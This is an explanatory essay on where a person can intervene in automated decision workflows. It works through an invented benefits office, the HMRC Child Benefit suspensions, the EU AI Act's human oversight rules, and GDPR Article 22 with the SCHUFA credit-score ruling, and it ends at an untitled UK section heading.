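# Where a Person Can Intervene in an Automated Workflow: Human Oversight Rules and the Methods for Applying Them

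## Automated workflows and the ways a person can intervene

An automated workflow is a sequence of steps, most of them done by software, that turns an input into an effect on someone. The input might be a benefit application or a list of airline passengers, and the effect might be that a payment starts or stops. Companies and public bodies have run such workflows for decades, but AI now performs steps that used to need a caseworker's judgement. Legislators have responded by requiring that people be able to oversee the riskier systems. Most of these laws do not specify the step at which a person must be able to intervene. Engineers who design aircraft and other hazardous systems have faced much the same question for longer, and their methods can help a benefits office answer it.

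The order of steps in a workflow matters because each step takes the previous step's output as given. If software misreads a payslip, the income calculation will be wrong, but the resulting decision will look consistent to anyone who checks it against the calculated income. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor [EDPS], 2025) warns that what an operator sees as one recommendation often contains a series of decisions the system has already made.

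### An invented benefits office

The office below does not exist, and its figures are made up. It handles 1,000 cases a day in six steps.

| Step | What the software does | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the claimant's documents | Before 16:00 |
| 2 | Calculates income from records | Before 16:00 |
| 3 | Scores the risk of fraud | Before 16:00 |
| 4 | Decides entitlement and amount | 16:00, for all cases |
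| 5 | Sends the notice | 16:05 |
| 6 | Releases or stops payment | 22:00 |

The workflow can run without caseworkers. About 200 of the day's decisions are adverse, meaning that they refuse, cut or stop a benefit. At eight minutes a case, four caseworkers can each review 60 cases in an eight-hour day, for a total of 240.

Eight minutes per case is realistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check a food-benefit case for income errors alone, and where a broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. The invented caseworkers can therefore look over most of a file, but they would hardly have time to phone an employer. Eight minutes is if anything generous, because sixty cases a day at that pace leaves no time for breaks.

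The EU's AI Act would class much of this office's software as high-risk AI, which faces the Act's strictest requirements because of its purpose or the product it is part of. The European Commission's published examples of high-risk AI include systems that decide on eligibility and systems that flag applications for a fraud check, even if a human case handler then takes over. A tool that only summarises medical reports can avoid the strict rules, but the Commission's reasoning depends on a case handler having to review the relevant information before deciding, and step 1 in the invented office has no such reviewer.

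A provider and a deployer usually share responsibility for a system like this. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the Act's definitions, defines the provider as the body that builds an AI system or commissions one, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. An office that commissions its own software and runs it under its own name is both. Where the two are separate, the deployer mostly has to work with the controls the provider built. For example, a caseworker cannot hold a single payment unless the software has that function.

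### What "a human in the loop" leaves out

If the office announces that it keeps "a human in the loop", it could mean several things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase to mean that a person approves each decision. It describes someone who monitors and steps in on exceptions as "on" the loop, and someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as "over" it. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), the phrase means that the AI drives the decisions and involves people selectively. The EU's expert group on AI defined it in 2019 as the capability to intervene in every decision, wording that *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats, but people may not use that capability. The office might therefore mean that a caseworker signs off all 1,000 cases, that the software passes a dozen odd ones to a caseworker,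 or that a caseworker could open any file but normally opens none.

Some of the confusion about the phrase "human in the loop" comes from its earlier uses in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human had to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human's responses helped to train the model.

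Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want people to use the "in the loop" metaphor far more sparingly. Early remote-control systems had a loop, in which sensors sent readings to a person, who sent instructions back to the machine. But a benefits decision mostly runs one way, from the documents to the claimant's bank account. People also talk of keeping a colleague "in the loop" when they only mean passing on news, so the phrase can suggest that someone has control when they are only being informed. Wilson and colleagues would rather know who is involved and where, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

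A British case shows how much the point at which a person intervenes can matter. It involved simple data matching, with no reported use of AI. In 2024, HMRC, the UK tax authority, ran a pilot that matched Child Benefit claimants against Home Office travel data to find people who had left the country. HMRC, which pays the benefit, knew that the data could not establish where anyone lived, because they included people who had booked a trip but never travelled. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff in the pilot first checked payroll records for signs that claimants still worked in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone or changed any payments.

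For the first rollout, in August 2025, HMRC moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after it had suspended the payments. It did this because experienced staff were not available in time and it judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, and many of the people who had lost their payments were eligible. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland across the land border, so the data showed no return. The National Audit Office estimates that in 59% of the cases investigated, HMRC confirmed the claimant was eligible or dropped the case because of the payroll check, compared with 46% in the pilot. The comparison is rough because other things also changed, and HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone.

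John-Paul Marks of HMRC wrote in a November 2025 letter, republished by Beyond the Vote (2025), that HMRC takes no automated decisions to end entitlement. This does not contradict the account above, because families lost the money at the start of the process and entitlement ended only at the last step. Since March 2026, the payroll check has again come at the start, and claimants get a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

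### Gates, veto windows and after-the-fact reviews

An intervention point is a place in a workflow where a named person can change, block or stop what happens next. A gate holds the workflow until a person approves the next step. A veto window is a period in which a person may block an action that will otherwise go ahead automatically. An after-the-fact review takes place once the action has taken effect, so the reviewer can only reverse the action or compensate for it.

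A gate and a veto window have different effects if all four caseworkers are off sick. With a gate before step 5, no notices go out that day, including the ones with good news. With a veto window, all 1,000 go out at 16:05 as usual.

SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, has checks before and after payment. In a preauthorization review, Chohlas-Wood explains, an experienced reviewer checks a case before the benefits go out. The review can be brief and may cover only income, and any error goes back to the original caseworker to correct. Quality control, which the federal government requires, takes place after payment and covers a random sample of cases. Auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information. This check is far more thorough, but the household has already received the money, and the findings serve mainly to estimate the state's error rate.

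Official sources differ on whether the later kind of check counts as oversight. In 2025, the EDPS focused on the period before an output takes effect. Eight months later, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) applied the term "human oversight" to measures both during and after a system's operation.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes gates from veto windows by the person's causal role. Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and they call this role constitutive. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and that person can step in to prevent, modify or override one. They call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch. An older scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and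 Wickens in 2000, places the two one step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux object that the scale does not reflect the change in kind in the human's causal role between those two levels.

The definitions also cover a caseworker who watches the decisions and lets every one through. She is in the loop if the notices need her sign-off, even if she gives them little thought. Otherwise, she has no effect on that day's output, although she would stop a bad decision if she saw one.

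Baum and Laux conclude from this that oversight, which the AI Act calls for, is a corrective role. Someone who must click "approve" before the process can continue is part of that process and may exercise no judgement over it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts their taxonomy, holds that a gate provides no oversight when people approve routinely. Gates can still be useful, since a caseworker who reads the file before approving it can catch an error. Baum and Laux accept that one person may both work in the process and oversee it, though they worry that this person loses the critical distance needed for oversight.

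They also sort corrective roles by timing. In a synchronous role, a person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, even if hours pass first. For example, a caseworker who opens one of the 16:00 decisions at 19:00 can still stop the payment, but the notice has already gone out. In an asynchronous role, the person reviews logs daily or weekly and changes how the system will behave in future. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* puts its own setting, a periodic review, in this category. In an anticipatory role, the person sets limits in advance and revises them in light of the results.

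Correcting a single case after the decision has taken effect is common, but it fits the scheme badly. A caseworker who restores a payment that the system wrongly stopped has neither prevented the decision from taking effect nor changed how the system will treat the next case. Her intervention is still the one that matters to the claimant. After-the-fact review, as defined above, includes correcting single cases as well as studying logs.

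### How the answer depends on dividing the process

Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on what one takes the process to be, so the answer can vary within a single system. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving vehicle that needs human confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route around traffic unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The person in the vehicle is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. That person has no role during emergency braking, but may have one beforehand if the vehicle allows changes to the braking sensitivity.

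The benefits office has the same difficulty. Suppose a caseworker must confirm every income figure before step 3 can start (leaving aside that four caseworkers could not check 1,000). The workflow as a whole has a human in the loop, because it cannot produce a decision without a person. But no person is involved in step 3, the fraud score, or step 4, the entitlement decision. Both descriptions are accurate, and an office that wants to look careful will describe the workflow as a whole.

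### The same caseworker in three places

A caseworker who reviews cases after step 2 has the documents and the calculated income, but no fraud score or decision yet. If the software has treated a yearly bonus as monthly pay, she can correct the figure, and every later step will use the corrected one. She cannot pick out the 200 adverse cases, because no decisions exist yet, and she cannot catch later errors, such as step 4 misapplying a rule about housing costs.

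After step 4 she can see the outcome and go straight to the adverse decisions. The misread bonus is harder to find at this point because she has to go back to the payslip to notice it, and correcting it means rerunning the score and the decision. Until 16:05 she can stop the notice, but a single review takes longer than the five minutes she has. From then until 22:00 she can still change or hold the payment, but the claimant may already have read that the benefit has ended, and the office will have to send a second letter that contradicts the first. The office could give her either a gate or a veto window here. With a gate, 16:05 would become the earliest time a notice could leave.

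She may also be able to intervene in more than a single case. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator pause or halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. If she used it at 21:30 because the day's decisions looked wrong, she would also delay the money of everyone whose case had been decided correctly.

After step 6, when the money has or hasn't gone out, she can still reinstate a benefit, pay the arrears or ask for an overpayment back. She may know more than anyone did at 16:00, because claimants have started to phone. HMRC was in this position after it wrongly suspended families' payments. It handled over 22,500 calls, and in a 2026 letter to Parliament it reported that it had apologised, reinstated awards and backdated the payments. Backdated payments restore the missing money, but they arrive too late for bills that were due in the meantime. Enquiries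 began in August 2025. The National Audit Office found that by the end of December HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries in which it confirmed the claimant as eligible, so some families were still waiting in the new year.

A caseworker at this point can also notice that one kind of payslip keeps causing errors and ask the provider to fix step 1. How late she is depends on how the process is divided. If the benefit is monthly, a review the morning after a payment run comes too late for that payment but well before the next one.

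## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act fixes and leaves open

Article 14 of the AI Act sets human oversight requirements for every high-risk AI system. It lists what people must be able to do with such a system, from understanding its limits to switching it off. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is the only use for which it specifies when people have to act. The invented benefits office therefore has to work out its intervention points from general wording and from choices that the Act leaves to the provider and the deployer.

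This section uses the wording of the European Commission's online text *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Those amendments postponed the high-risk rules but did not change Article 14.

### Who may act, on what and when

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". That phrase is the provision's only reference to time. A provider therefore cannot count testing before delivery as oversight, but the phrase otherwise allows oversight at very different times. A caseworker who corrects an income figure at 15:00 is acting while the system is in use, and so is a colleague who reads the logs the next morning.

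Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider of benefits software could foresee, for instance, that a busy office will approve refusals in bulk. The aim has some bearing on the timing of oversight. A caseworker who finds a wrongful refusal after the claimant has missed a rent payment can no longer prevent the harm, but she can still keep it from getting worse, which the word "minimise" seems to allow.

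Under Article 14(3), the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. In the benefits office, the provider would build in a button that holds a single payment, and the office, as deployer, would set up a rota that keeps someone at work until 22:00 to press it.

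Article 14(4), the most detailed paragraph, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. They need to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Point (d) lets them decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) lets them intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

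Points (d) and (e) partly settle what a person can act on. The phrase "in any particular situation" in point (d) is hard to read as anything but a power over single cases, while the stop button in point (e) is a power over the whole system. A provider whose only control was an emergency switch would therefore probably fall short, because a caseworker could set aside the software's answer for one claimant only by stopping everyone else's case as well.

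Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be enabled to do, but it is much vaguer about who they are and when they act. It leaves the deployer to choose the overseers and decide how many to assign. The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a simple system needs less. The paragraph doesn't set a deadline for acting, the share of cases someone must look at, or the step in a workflow at which a person should intervene.

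### Being able to intervene and having to intervene

Almost everything in Article 14 concerns whether people are able to oversee the system. Suppose the benefits software displays each of the day's 1,000 decisions next to a working "change" button. The provider may well have complied with Article 14 even if the four caseworkers spend the whole day on the phone and never open the screen. Article 14's wording fits Baum and Laux's view that oversight under the Act is a corrective role, in which a person can intervene but the process does not need her input to continue.

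Whether the office has complied is a separate question that depends mostly on Article 26 of the Act, which sets out deployers' duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. An office that gave its caseworkers no time to look at the screen would struggle to show that it had met either duty.

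Article 26 contains one duty to intervene. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk, as defined in Article 79(1), even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The duty falls on the deployer rather than on any one caseworker, and it concerns the whole system. Because it begins only when the deployer has reason for concern, it may not arise if the deployer never checks the system.

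Under the two articles, a caseworker who notices that the software has counted a yearly bonus as monthly pay has the power to correct the figure, but neither article requires her to check the payslip.

### Override, reverse and stop

The powers in points (d) and (e) cannot all be used at the same moment. The Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse", but on their ordinary meanings each can be used only once the workflow has reached a certain stage.

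| Power | What it needs | When the benefits office could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Not use the system | A case the software has not yet processed | Before step 1 |
| Disregard or override an output | An output that has not yet taken effect | From 16:00 until 16:05 for a notice, or until 22:00 for a payment |
| Reverse an output | An output that has taken effect | After 16:05 for a notice, or after 22:00 for a payment |
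| Stop the system | Steps that have not yet run | Before 22:00, if the aim is to prevent that day's payments |

The times in the table are for the final decision. A caseworker could also override an intermediate output, such as the income figure, before the software uses it at 16:00.

Suppose a provider offers no way to change a decision between 16:00 and 22:00 but makes it easy to reinstate a benefit the next morning. Taken literally, point (d) might be satisfied, because it says "disregard, override or reverse" and the caseworker can reverse the output. The earlier paragraphs of Article 14 support a better objection. They require oversight to aim at preventing or minimising harm and to match the risk, and a next-day correction does little for someone who needed the money that night. But this is an argument about proportion, and a provider could answer it by pointing to emergency payments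 or a low error rate.

A stop button is useful only until the system finishes its work. At 21:30 it could prevent the whole payment run. By 22:05 the run would be over, and the caseworkers would have to go back to reversing cases one at a time. Pressing the button halfway through might leave some claimants paid and others not, which is not a safe state for those left unpaid. Article 14 specifies only the result that the provider has to reach, not how to engineer a safe stop.

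Article 14 also does not explicitly require the stop button to work on the payment program. The article applies to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A payment program that works through a fixed list at 22:00 infers nothing, so it is probably not an AI system. Yet the claimant loses the money at step 6. A stop button on the AI that decides entitlement might have no effect on a payment file that has already left it. The provider could address this through a measure for the deployer, such as instructing the office to connect the button to its payment program.

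### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification systems, is much more exact. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Suppose a football stadium, in a country that allows it, uses cameras to look for banned fans. When the software reports a match, the stadium may not turn the visitor away, or make any other decision based on the match, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

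This two-person check is the only gate in Article 14. The article fixes how many people check, what they check and when they do it, which is after the match and before any action or decision based on it. The system can keep comparing other faces in the meantime. The word "separately" suggests that both people examine the match themselves, since a second person who only countersigns would add little, but the article does not specify how the checks should work.

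If the benefits office had to apply a rule like this to its 200 adverse decisions, it would need 400 reviews a day, but its four caseworkers can do only 240.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A police force therefore needs a law to rely on and cannot exempt itself simply because it is short of staff. The exemption is still wide, because police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of this technology. The rest of Article 14 continues to apply to exempted systems.

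Article 26(10) adds a separate rule for police who use "post-remote" identification, which searches recorded material rather than a live feed, to look for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must ask a judicial or administrative authority to authorise the use, either before the search or, if they have already begun, without undue delay and within 48 hours. An exception covers the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. They may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the basis of the system's output.

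### Who chooses the point in every other case

For all other high-risk systems, the choice begins with the provider. The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out a risk management process in which the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluates them and adopts measures targeted at them. Providers who follow this process can reach different answers. A provider of benefits software might find that misread payslips cause most wrongful refusals, and that a check after step 2 would catch them. Another provider with the same findings might prefer to improve the payslip reader and put the person after step 4.

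The provider must then turn its findings into oversight measures under Article 14(3). It identifies both kinds of measure, including those the deployer will carry out. Under Article 13, it must describe them in the instructions for use, together with the technical measures that help the deployer interpret the system's output.

Article 26 requires the deployer to take appropriate measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. The deployer can organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures, but it must still comply with other laws. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

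The instructions can therefore be stricter than Article 14. If the provider writes that a caseworker must approve every refusal before the notice goes out, the office has to arrange a gate between steps 4 and 5, although Article 14 does not require one there. If the provider writes that a person must approve all 1,000 decisions, the office will need 17 caseworkers at eight minutes a case. It has four, so it would have to hire more, put fewer cases through the software or find another product. If the instructions only require "supervision by qualified staff", the office can put its caseworkers almost anywhere in the workflow. A provider that sells to many offices has some reason to write loosely, because it cannot know when each office runs its payments.

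In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI agency (AESIA, 2025) instead leaves it to the deployer to determine how much autonomy the system has, and expects the provider to build the mechanisms for that level. This makes sense for software made to order, and AESIA expects the deployer to set out its requirements in advance and check them in acceptance tests. It fits less well with a finished product, because the provider has already identified the oversight measures before an office buys it. The way the work is divided makes no difference to an office that is both provider and deployer, because it has to choose the point where a person can intervene and then write instructions for its own staff.

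The choice of where to place the human check can change after the system is in use. Deployers have to pass relevant information from their monitoring back to the provider, and Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from data gathered after the system goes on the market. If caseworkers keep reversing refusals because of one kind of payslip, the provider should learn of it and may have to reconsider where the check belongs.

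### Does a person have to approve each decision?

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, even where the volume of actions is high. It is wary of relying on a human on the loop, who oversees actions afterwards and can reverse them, because the effect on someone's fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse.

One of AESIA's two running examples closely resembles the benefits office. An automatic system analyses families' requests for aid and proposes an amount, and a public official validates each proposal against the family's economic and social information. AESIA considers a human in the loop necessary here, mainly because of what the decision means for the family, but also because the decision can wait for an official. Its other example is a smart insulin pump, where a doctor validates or adjusts each dose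 the system proposes.

The Act can also be read more narrowly, as requiring approval beforehand only where the risk that remains after the provider's other safeguards makes it necessary. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, make this reading attractive because they are partly meant to work without someone approving every intermediate step. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret that phrase as covering both agents that need a person to confirm each action and fully autonomous ones. But the definition only determines what counts as an AI system, and a high-risk system might still need approval at every step.

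The text of Article 14 better fits the narrower view, that not every high-risk system has to wait for a person's approval. Article 14(3) makes oversight depend on the system's level of autonomy, which would be odd if they all had to wait. Article 14(4)(d) includes a power to reverse outputs, which would be much less necessary if no output could take effect without approval. The drafters evidently could have required human confirmation before action for every high-risk system, but the two-person rule requires it only for remote biometric identification.

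It would be strange for Article 14 to require a person's approval for every system without saying so, and spell out only the stricter two-person rule in Article 14(5). A defender of the Spanish position could still argue that Article 14(5) only adds a second person to an approval that every system already needs. The wording does not completely rule this out, because the two-person rule applies "in addition" to the other measures.

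Article 14(2) also gives the narrower view some support, since oversight is meant to address risks "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. But "in particular" does not mean "only", so oversight has a purpose even when the remaining risk is low. The paragraph also does not set a level of remaining risk at which prior approval becomes compulsory, so providers have to judge that themselves and could reasonably disagree.

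AESIA's position is easier to defend as advice than as a reading of the law, and AESIA mostly presents it as advice. Its guide, dated December 2025, is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the EU had amended the Act. The advice is good for refusals, where a mistake can leave a family without money for food. As a general rule it is incomplete, because AESIA contrasts approval before an action with reversal afterwards and omits the veto window. A caseworker who can block a payment until 22:00 can stop it without approving every payment or reversing one afterwards. AESIA's worry about effects that are hard to reverse is a reason to intervene before they occur, but a veto window also allows this. The worry supports requiring approval only if one also thinks that nobody will use the veto, which may be a fair assumption in an understaffed office.

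In the benefits office, the two readings would differ most over the 800 or so decisions a day that are not adverse. AESIA would have an official validate those too, which makes sense because an award can be too low. On the narrower reading, the provider could let them through without validation if its other safeguards left little risk of underpayment. Both readings could easily lead to a gate for the 200 adverse decisions.

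### What the Commission's draft guidelines add

An office might avoid these questions if its software falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, suggests that adding a person is unlikely to keep software out of that category.

For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding on essential public benefits, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Having a caseworker approve the result does not change that purpose. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so its presence cannot be a reason to call a system low-risk.

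The way out is Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
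- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. For other systems, human involvement can help a provider show that a condition applies, but only as evidence of how little the AI contributes. Software that tidies the wording of a letter a caseworker has already written might qualify, but software that drafts a refusal for her to approve with a click would be much harder to exempt because the AI has made the assessment.

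Splitting a system into small parts does not by itself exempt it either. Where several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission classifies them as one system, and it does the same for AI agents that work through linked actions. A procedural or preparatory part can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. Step 1 in the benefits office may not meet this test, even though it only reads documents, because its output feeds the income calculation, which feeds the decision. The fraud score in step 3 would probably count as profiling anyway.

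This approach closes a loophole, but the draft treats linked systems as a whole only to classify them, so it does not settle which outputs a person must be able to override. If the AI in steps 1 to 4 counts as one system, its "output" under Article 14(4) could be just the entitlement decision, and a caseworker who can override that decision has what the Act requires. If each step has its own output, she should also be able to override the income figure before the software uses it.

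The draft is also not binding. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft's chapter on general principles that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December. It has also promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those would be the natural place to explain Article 14, but no guidelines on it seem to have come out yet.

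### The draft standard on human oversight

A technical standard may add more detail. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a set of standards for high-risk AI. One of them, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), covers only human oversight. Older documents, including AESIA's guide and Nannini and colleagues' paper, place human oversight in prEN 18229-1, but that part now covers only logging, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows.

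The draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. As of its last update on 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) listed only one of the requested standards as published, the one on quality management. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

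The draft does not give a provider the legal protection that a finished standard can. Once the EU publishes the reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. A provider could then defend its choice of intervention point by showing that it followed the standard.

The full text is for sale, but the DIN preview includes the table of contents. Under risk management, it lists clauses on "reaction timeframe", the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, and overload and conflict. The drafters evidently connect oversight with how much time and how much work a person has, neither of which Article 14 mentions.

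The draft's headings sort oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It seems to count at least some checks made afterwards as oversight, although whether such checks qualify is disputed. No heading outside the biometric part mentions approval beforehand. This is weak evidence that the draft leaves it out, because the contents list does not show how the clauses work. An alert, for example, could hold a case until someone releases it.

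Disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition" each have their own clause, which supports reading them as distinct functions that a provider may need to build separately. The biometric part has headings on the technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs and on the independence of reviewers, both of which correspond closely to the two-person rule.

Even the finished standard is unlikely to specify which step a benefits office should choose. The public summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as not specific to any sector and intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider might learn from it how to work out a reaction time, but would still have to know that notices go out at 16:05.

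### When the rules start to apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The postponement came through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the benefits office's, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, probably including AESIA's insulin pump, apply from 2 August 2028.

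## Laws that tie human involvement to a particular step

Article 14 will not bind the hypothetical benefits office until December 2027, but the EU's data protection law already does, and it ties human involvement to "the decision". Other rules are more specific about when a person must be involved. Canada's federal government has required people to take part during the process as well as at the end, and some newer laws allow only a person to decide on one kind of harmful outcome, such as closing a worker's account.

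### When a person must take part in "the decision"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit clearly has such an effect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the article as a prohibition with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public benefits office would normally need a law that authorises it to automate these decisions fully.

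The article allows for human involvement at two different points. The office can avoid the prohibition by having a caseworker take part in the decision itself. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on data protection law, takes "solely" automated to mean without meaningful human intervention, so a caseworker who clicks "approve" without reading would not be enough.

Alternatively, the office can rely on an exception and let the software decide. Under the contract or consent exception, the person affected can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not require any of this to happen before the decision takes effect, so a claimant whose payment stopped at 22:00 might first hear from a caseworker the following week.

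Both routes assume that everyone knows which step is the decision. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to settle that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

### Why a credit score can be a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. As Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts, a consumer who had been refused credit because of such a score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase data. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and withheld the factors and their weights. The consumer complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took no action, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

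SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that the score was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The remaining condition was a significant effect, for which the Court relied on how banks behaved. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

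The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's act would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the gap was that SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic of the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not have the information.

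The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It left the German court to decide whether an exception applied. The Court also set no threshold for "strongly", and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what the word means in practice. Following poor scores in "almost all" cases is presumably enough, but it is unclear whether a bank that follows them 70% of the time draws on them "strongly".

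### Applying the judgment to the fraud score

The benefits office's software decides entitlement at step 4 without a caseworker. This is an automated decision on any reading, so Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment becomes important once the office puts a person at that step.

Suppose a caseworker now makes the step 4 decision whenever the fraud score from step 3 is high. One day, 50 claimants have high scores, and she refuses 48 of them. Because a high score almost always leads to refusal, step 3 starts to look like the decision. If she had refused 20, it would be easier to argue that the score had mostly determined whose claims she reviewed.

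The refusal rate is a crude test, though, because a careful caseworker who checked every file from scratch could also refuse 48 of the 50 if the score were very accurate. The office would have better evidence if she recorded her own conclusion before she saw the score.

There is also some doubt about how far the judgment extends. It concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas the same office carries out steps 3 and 4. A claimant can ask that office about both, so the gap in protection is smaller. If the office bought its scores from a company that kept the method secret, the facts would be much closer to SCHUFA's. It is even harder to say whether the judgment covers the income figure from step 2. That figure may determine the outcome more firmly than a credit score does, but adding up payslips is not obviously a "decision" about anyone.

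If the fraud score is the decision, putting a caseworker into step 3 would hardly help, because she cannot work out a statistical prediction by hand. The sensible remedy is to give her enough time and information at step 4 to reach a different answer from the software's. The judgment can show that a person was involved too late or too little to count, but the office still has to find a better arrangement.

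### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to confirm that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This change would help a lender more than a benefits office, which normally relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

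Member states appear to have resisted changing the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's draft compromise seemed to have dropped those changes. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that by March the AI Act amendments had become a separate proposal because their deadlines were more urgent. This let the EU postpone the high-risk rules in July without settling what happens to Article 22. The Council's text was only a first compromise, and the article can't change until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final version.

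### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

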